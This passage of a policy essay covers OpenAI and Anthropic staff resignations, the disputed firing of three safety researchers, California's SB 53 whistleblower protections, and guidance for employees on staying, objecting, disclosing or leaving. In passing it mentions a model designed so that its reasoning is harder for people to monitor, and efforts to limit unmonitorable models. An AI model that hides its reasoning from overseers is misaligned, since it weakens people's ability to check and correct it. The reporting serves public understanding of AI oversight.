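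David Robinson had the job closest to policy work. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, then resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He argued that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and should copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster (The News International (2026), *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He thought new laws alone would not be enough. A week later he said in a radio interview that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

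| Person | Main claim | Company's reply | Measurable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitzig | Advertising will push OpenAI to exploit users' confidences | Advertisements are labelled and don't affect answers | None apparent: the advertising went ahead |
| Coxon | Both companies are racing towards superintelligence and risking everyone's lives | No immediate comment, then broad agreement from Amodei | Over 100 million views overnight, and a senator's promise of a bill |
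| Robinson | OpenAI rushes from launch to launch without enough care | It keeps strengthening its safety and security practices | None apparent so far |

Coxon had by far the largest audience. By September 13, paddo reports, his posts had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI received. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk all called for a slowdown that month, but the July incidents had already given them a strong reason to do so. Two colleagues still at Anthropic had also confirmed much of what Coxon wrote, which probably made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee.

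Robinson's complaint could turn out to be more useful to a regulator than the statement "the culture is broken", because someone who has written 12 launch reports knows which checks the company shortened or skipped. Miles Brundage's gentler farewell in 2024 didn't identify any such checks either. A legislator can't write a rule against a bad culture, but could require a minimum time between a model's final safety test and its release.

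### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026. The first reports said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). All three worked on technical safety, including ways to monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

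According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the investigation began after a September news article about a new OpenAI model. The model's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that disappearing messages were switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

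OpenAI said publicly only that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had disclosed. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), the company added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." It also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

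The researchers responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the article and said it had damaged their own effort to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers, and worked with the knowledge of board members and top executives.

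Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. By her account, the department didn't, she opened a sensitive message by accident, and she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' account is more detailed, and OpenAI could rebut parts of it with dates and documents, but it may have legal reasons not to. Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, but the deleted messages might have shown whether the researchers were at fault. Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken a written rule that OpenAI had not enforced while it needed METR's help, and managers may have been more willing to enforce it against people campaigning against a design the company wanted to use.

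The researchers say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29, including whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answer matters particularly to policy staff, because OpenAI hires some of them to hear candid views from outside experts, and those conversations are hard to have if an employee can't tell which remarks are grounds for dismissal. The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside organisations, which it could do without conceding anything about their case.

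The other dismissal, reported by the Wall Street Journal in February 2026, was that of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, whose team wrote the rules for how people may use the company's products. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic conversations, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

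An outsider can't settle this case either. The order of events proves little, because people who object to a product sometimes also mistreat colleagues, and companies sometimes look for another reason to remove people who object. Beiermeister worked on product rules, not legislation, so her case isn't evidence about OpenAI's lobbying. But it could still make a policy analyst more cautious, whatever the reason for her dismissal.

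### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets some employees of frontier AI developers challenge such explanations in court. An employee who sues must show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

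The law covers disclosures by an employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

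These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, many of whom SB 1047 would have covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Many policy staff probably fall outside the law. The programme manager for Anthropic's scaling policy has a good claim to be managing these risks, but a state lobbyist almost certainly doesn't. An analyst who studies audit bills is somewhere in between, and no court seems to have decided such a case. California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees who report a suspected breach of any law to the government or a manager. This mainly leaves lobbyists and contractors unprotected when they learn of a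 serious danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 usually doesn't protect an employee who reports that their company misled a legislator. But it forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, so a safety employee could report a letter in which the company lied about test results. The law probably wouldn't protect an employee who reported a false claim that an audit would cost too much.

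SB 53 also protects disclosures only to the people it lists. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably qualified as safety employees, but the law might not have protected them even if they had given METR and Greenblatt evidence of a real danger, because neither is on the list. It also doesn't protect employees who go to journalists. The "right to warn" signatories therefore got the internal channel they asked for at large companies, but not their fourth request, which was protection for employees who go public after other channels fail.

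European law is broader. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public after an official report has failed. It is unclear how much it would help an analyst in San Francisco. A US bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect contractors and cover reports about dangers that break no existing law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave its staff extra federal protection, but only for reporting suspected shareholder fraud and a few related offences.

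### When to stay, object, disclose or leave

An employee has a good reason to stay if they can predict how they will change the company's conduct and the prediction comes true. Before each legislative session, they could write down two or three company positions they expect to influence and what the company would probably do without them. After two sessions, someone outside the company could compare these lists with the company's published letters and the amendments it requested. If the company did only what the employee predicted it would do without them, they should stop counting influence as a reason to stay.

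The best argument for staying after years without a visible success is that the employee may be most valuable in an emergency. That could be true, but the employee can test it. Someone who stays for this reason should be able to say what they would do in an emergency and whether they could reach the chief executive within a day. If a reorganisation has taken away that access, the argument no longer applies.

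A written objection is worth making when a draft letter contradicts the company's own technical staff, or asks legislators to remove a duty that those staff say the company can meet. The process has worked if the decision-maker answers the objection before the letter is sent, even if the answer is no. Keeping to these two cases is sensible because employees who object to everything risk becoming the official doubters Hirschman described. If nobody answers and the company's conduct is already public, the employee can consider criticising that conduct openly, as Achiam did. Management may then share less with the employee, which would affect a lobbyist sooner than a researcher.

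Before disclosing anything, an employee should have a document, a test result or first-hand knowledge of a specific danger or breach, and a lawyer should confirm that the law protects a report to the official they have in mind. One employee often sees only part of the evidence, and a false alarm could harm innocent colleagues and make the attorney general's office slower to act on the next report. The employee should therefore tell the official what they don't know as well as what they do. The law requires reasonable cause, not certainty, and an employee who waits to be certain of a catastrophe may not report it before it happens.

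The clearest reason to leave is that a manager tells the employee to say something to an official that the employee knows is false, and won't withdraw the instruction or accept a refusal. Another reason is that lobbyists keep citing the employee's presence to support positions the employee opposes, even after a written request to stop.

Colleagues will answer that resigning leaves them weaker and gives the post to someone less careful. They may be right about the next letter. But the same argument would justify staying after any number of false statements, and managers who have heard it will stop believing that anyone will leave. An employee can reduce what is lost by resigning if they tell the manager what would make them leave while the threat might still change the decision, and find out whether colleagues would leave too.

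Someone who resigns should go public if they can name a specific decision, its date and what the company should have done instead. Confidentiality agreements may forbid those details, leaving them to choose between a vague warning and silence. A vague warning can still prompt a senator to have the company answer questions under oath, but the senator needs some idea of what to ask.
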